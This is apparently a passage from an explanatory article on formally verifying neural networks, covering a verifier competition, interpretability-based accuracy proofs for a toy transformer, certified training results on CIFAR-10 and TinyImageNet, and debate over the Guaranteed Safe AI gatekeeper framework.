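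AI has already changed how researchers build these tools. Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers list no wrong answers for it. Other tools made mistakes, including NeuralSAT, in fourth place, which had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a small independent program can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone who relies on a result usually has to trust the whole verifier, as users of Static Driver Verifier did.

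### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee about one particular network on all its inputs, with a proof short enough to be practical. Their method relies on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out which algorithm a network has learned. They aim to prove that the network's accuracy is at least b, for as high a b as possible.

The researchers tested the method on a toy task in which a small transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows more than 64-fold with each number added to the sequence.

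Studying the networks showed that they find the largest number by giving each number in the sequence a weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the sequence 7, 9, 2, 8, the 9 gets about 73% of the total weight, the 8 about 21%, and the other two numbers the rest. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so it picks 9.

Knowing this, the researchers could check far fewer sequences. One proof looks only at sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last, and possibly one other. To cover 7, 9, 2, 8, it checks sequences made from 9, 8 and 7 and from 9, 8 and 2, and allows for the worst order. Other proofs use more of the explanation and do even less computation:

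| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement of the bounds | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because the explanation does not quite match the real networks, and these proofs have to use the worst case for anything it leaves out.

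Each theorem has two parts. The first is a general argument that, for every network of this design, a certain calculation on the parameters never gives a number higher than the true accuracy. The second is that calculation for one particular network. After retraining, only the calculation has to run again, whereas proofs about existing code seldom carry over so well when the code is rewritten. Gross and colleagues reused their proofs in this way on all 151 networks, and tested the approach on another 604 trained for sequences of other lengths.

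The main obstacle is what they call structureless error, the part of a network's behaviour that looks like noise and has no known explanation. Suppose ten components each add an unexplained error between −1 and 1, and the right answer leads the next-best one by 5. The errors will mostly cancel out, and their total will usually stay below 4. But without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, so it fails even though the network is nearly always right. Larger networks have many more components, so the gap between typical and worst-case error can grow quickly.

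Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have taken the method further. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to judge explanations of networks. A verifier program receives the network's parameters and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed bound on performance. A better explanation gives a tighter bound with less computation. This helps interpretability researchers, who need a way to tell true explanations from merely plausible ones. Judging explanations is also a more modest aim than proving that a powerful system is safe. Gross and Agrawal have since worked on existing software too, on the team behind Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries.

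Unlike most real tasks, the toy task also had a complete specification, "output the largest number," which a programmer could implement in one line of code.

### Training a network to be provable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify. The absolute value of x, for example, is also

> y = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

For x between −1 and 1, the first term lies in [0, 2] and −x lies in [−1, 1], so simply adding these ranges gives [−1, 3]. That is twice as wide as the range for the first network. A tool called ReluSplitter uses this difference to create test problems, rewriting networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify.

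Certified training instead makes the network easier to verify as it is trained. At each step, the program computes bounds on the network's outputs for slightly altered inputs, and adds a penalty if those bounds allow a wrong answer. Training then favours parameters for which quick, crude bounds are good enough. The seL4 programmers did something similar by hand when they avoided features of C that would complicate the proof.

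Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. The training method averages two penalties, one for mistakes that a simulated attack finds and one for mistakes that the bounds cannot rule out. In the table, "proved accuracy" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the answer. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

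| Images and permitted change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
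| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Networks trained without aiming for proof classify well over 95% of them correctly. Training for proof therefore lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points for a change of 2/255, which most people wouldn't notice, and by nearly 40 for a change of 8/255. The guarantee covers only some of the images that the network classifies correctly.

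In the first row, the verifier failed to prove robustness for 1,750 of the 8,354 correctly classified images. At most 658 of those failures were timeouts. For at least 1,092 images, a permitted change produces a wrong answer, so a faster verifier could help with only a minority of the failures.

The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower proved accuracy. Because some checks timed out, its true robustness could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may well be more robust than the standard one as well. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time.

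Building for verification in this way takes very little human effort compared with seL4, because engineers can keep the same network design and training data and change only the penalty. The main drawback is that the network does its job less well, whereas the seL4 team largely avoided sacrificing speed. A systematic review by Newcomb and Ochoa, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, finds that applying formal methods to large models and integrating them with training remain open problems.

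### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Much of the concern about powerful AI has little to do with altered pixels. People worry about what a system might do to the world, for instance by helping someone release a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for guarantees about such effects. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
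- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI system plans how to run a power grid. One line can safely carry 100 megawatts, so the specification requires its flow to stay below that. According to the world model, the line carries 60% of a city's demand, and demand in the next hour will be between 140 and 160 megawatts. The verifier multiplies 160 megawatts by 0.6, gets 96, and approves the plan.

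This check doesn't depend on how the AI system works inside. A gatekeeper program could examine every plan and stop any that lacks a proof, even if the planner were a huge network that nobody understands. The approach therefore avoids having to prove things about billions of parameters, but somebody has to supply the world model and the specification instead.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They also argue that advanced AI will soon make this technically feasible by automating formal verification and mechanistic interpretability.

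Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees about the real world. Dickson compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use to estimate how much force a building or bridge can take. Those models are useful, but engineers treat the results as estimates, whereas proponents of the proposal add a formal specification and expect very strong guarantees. A proof requires exact rules and known starting conditions, and Dickson argues that nobody has either for threats that involve biology or human society.

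The grid example has the same weakness. If a fault elsewhere shifts current onto the line so that it carries 70% of demand, the flow could reach 112 megawatts. The line would overheat, and the proof would still be correct, but only for a grid without that shift in current. The power-grid problems in the verification competition have a milder form of this weakness, since their proposers admit that the changes in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

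One reply is to replace exact values with ranges wide enough to contain the truth. If the line's share of demand could be anything from 50% to 70%, the verifier would reject the plan, and the operators would have to limit demand to about 142 megawatts. Engineers already handle uncertainty this way, and it answers the objection for systems whose physics people understand well. However, the gatekeeper also rejects many plans that would have been safe. The reply is much weaker for a system that gives advice or writes software for strangers, because nobody knows how to put trustworthy bounds on what readers will do with a text.

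Supporters of formal methods also point out that the alternatives get worse as AI gets stronger. Tests can give good estimates of how often a system fails if its real use resembles the tests. But an attacker looks for cases that the tests missed, and a very capable AI system could find nearly all of them. On this view, a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, however hard the proof is to get. The argument makes a convincing case for something better than testing, but it doesn't show that a suitable proof is possible. An attacker can also target the world model's assumptions, for example by tampering with a sensor, so the model has to cover such attacks too.

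The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach and hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, frontier AI then advanced faster than expected, and the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for the programme. This change of priorities leaves less of the money for training models for the purpose, but it isn't evidence against the framework.

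Some researchers aim for guarantees about language models themselves. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the summary of a keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, describes methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. It reports stronger guarantees of generalisation than benchmarks or red teaming can give. Such guarantees usually concern how often something goes wrong over a described range of conversations. They can be very useful, but they differ in kind from a proof that something never happens.

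Formal methods can also protect the ordinary software that AI systems depend on. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. People wrote that software, and much of it is existing code, so the survey bears on the routes in earlier sections but leaves open what anyone could prove about a trained model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* describes a request from a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under control. The researcher's plans depended heavily on SSH, a program for secure remote login, and they wanted somebody to make sure it wasn't broken.

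### How far the comparison holds

Existing code usually has no written specification, but its programmers had some purpose in mind, and engineers can often recover enough of it to write a contract. Many networks never had an underlying specification to recover. Nobody can define in logic which arrangements of pixels show a cat, which is largely why people train networks on examples. Networks used as controllers or for collision avoidance are closer to ordinary code, because engineers can say which outputs would be dangerous.

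Networks also have no equivalent of crash-freedom, the property Claude proved for existing libraries, which is easy to specify and worth proving for almost any program. A typical network is a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple functions such as ReLU, with no pointers to misuse. The software that runs it may well crash, but engineers can verify that software as ordinary code. Local robustness is the nearest substitute, since it has the same form for every image classifier. Robustness is much harder to define for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

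Second, existing code is often poorly divided into modules, and a network resembles a very bad case of this. The PikeOS team struggled with small functions that shared data, but each function at least had a name and a recognisable job. A network has layers, but nobody knows in advance what the numbers passing between them mean, so there is no obvious contract to write at the boundary. Gross and colleagues did find useful parts in their small transformer, which made the much shorter proof possible. This route depends on whether people or AI systems can do the same in a large model, with tight enough bounds.

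The machine model is simpler for a network than for a kernel, because a network has no interrupts and usually no shared data structures. But networks have a problem similar to the overflow in binary search, because verifiers often model arithmetic with exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers of limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore classify an input differently if it is close to the border between two classes.

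The competition's rules had to take this into account. A counterexample counts fully only if its input meets the stated limits exactly and a fixed reference program confirms that the output breaks the property. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that reports a proof, so both can score for opposite answers about the same network. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. A company that runs the network on different hardware would have to check again whether the property holds.

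The comparison with software fits least well for retraining, and the difference mostly favors networks. Nobody can automatically rewrite a kernel to make proofs easier, but certified training does roughly that for a small classifier. Networks, like software, can also be restructured for verification. One set of competition problems comes from a database system that uses a tree of small networks, where the first selects which of the others to run. Verifiers couldn't handle that selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original tree.

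Retraining is much less attractive for a large language model, because it costs a great deal of money and a loss of accuracy like the one on CIFAR-10 would make the product useless. Nobody has shown that certified training works at that scale. Later fine-tuning would also change the parameters, so each release would need a new proof.

AI could still make proof after training easier, as it has for software. Vibecheck shows that models can write competitive verifiers. They could probably also suggest thousands of explanations of a network's internals, and a method like that of Gross and colleagues would show which ones lead to good bounds. A wrong explanation would only waste computing time, because the bound is valid whatever explanation it started from. This would considerably reduce the human effort, although structureless error would remain a problem if parts of the network have no simple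 explanation.

Making proofs easy to produce doesn't help if nobody can state the property to be proved. To prove that a chatbot never deceives its users, a model would need a definition of deception in terms of the chatbot's inputs and outputs. The model could also propose definitions, but people would have to judge them, and they would be far less familiar than a contract for a sorting function.

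The sensible choice therefore depends on the kind of network. A small controller with clear safety limits is a good candidate for proof, and its developers should train it with the verifier in mind, because retraining takes little compute and the property to prove is known. For an image classifier already in service, engineers can produce useful robustness proofs for selected inputs, but they cannot prove that it recognises what it should. For a large language model, the best available use of formal verification is to put verified software around the unverified model. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly recommends guarding AI components with simpler parts that engineers can assure by conventional means.
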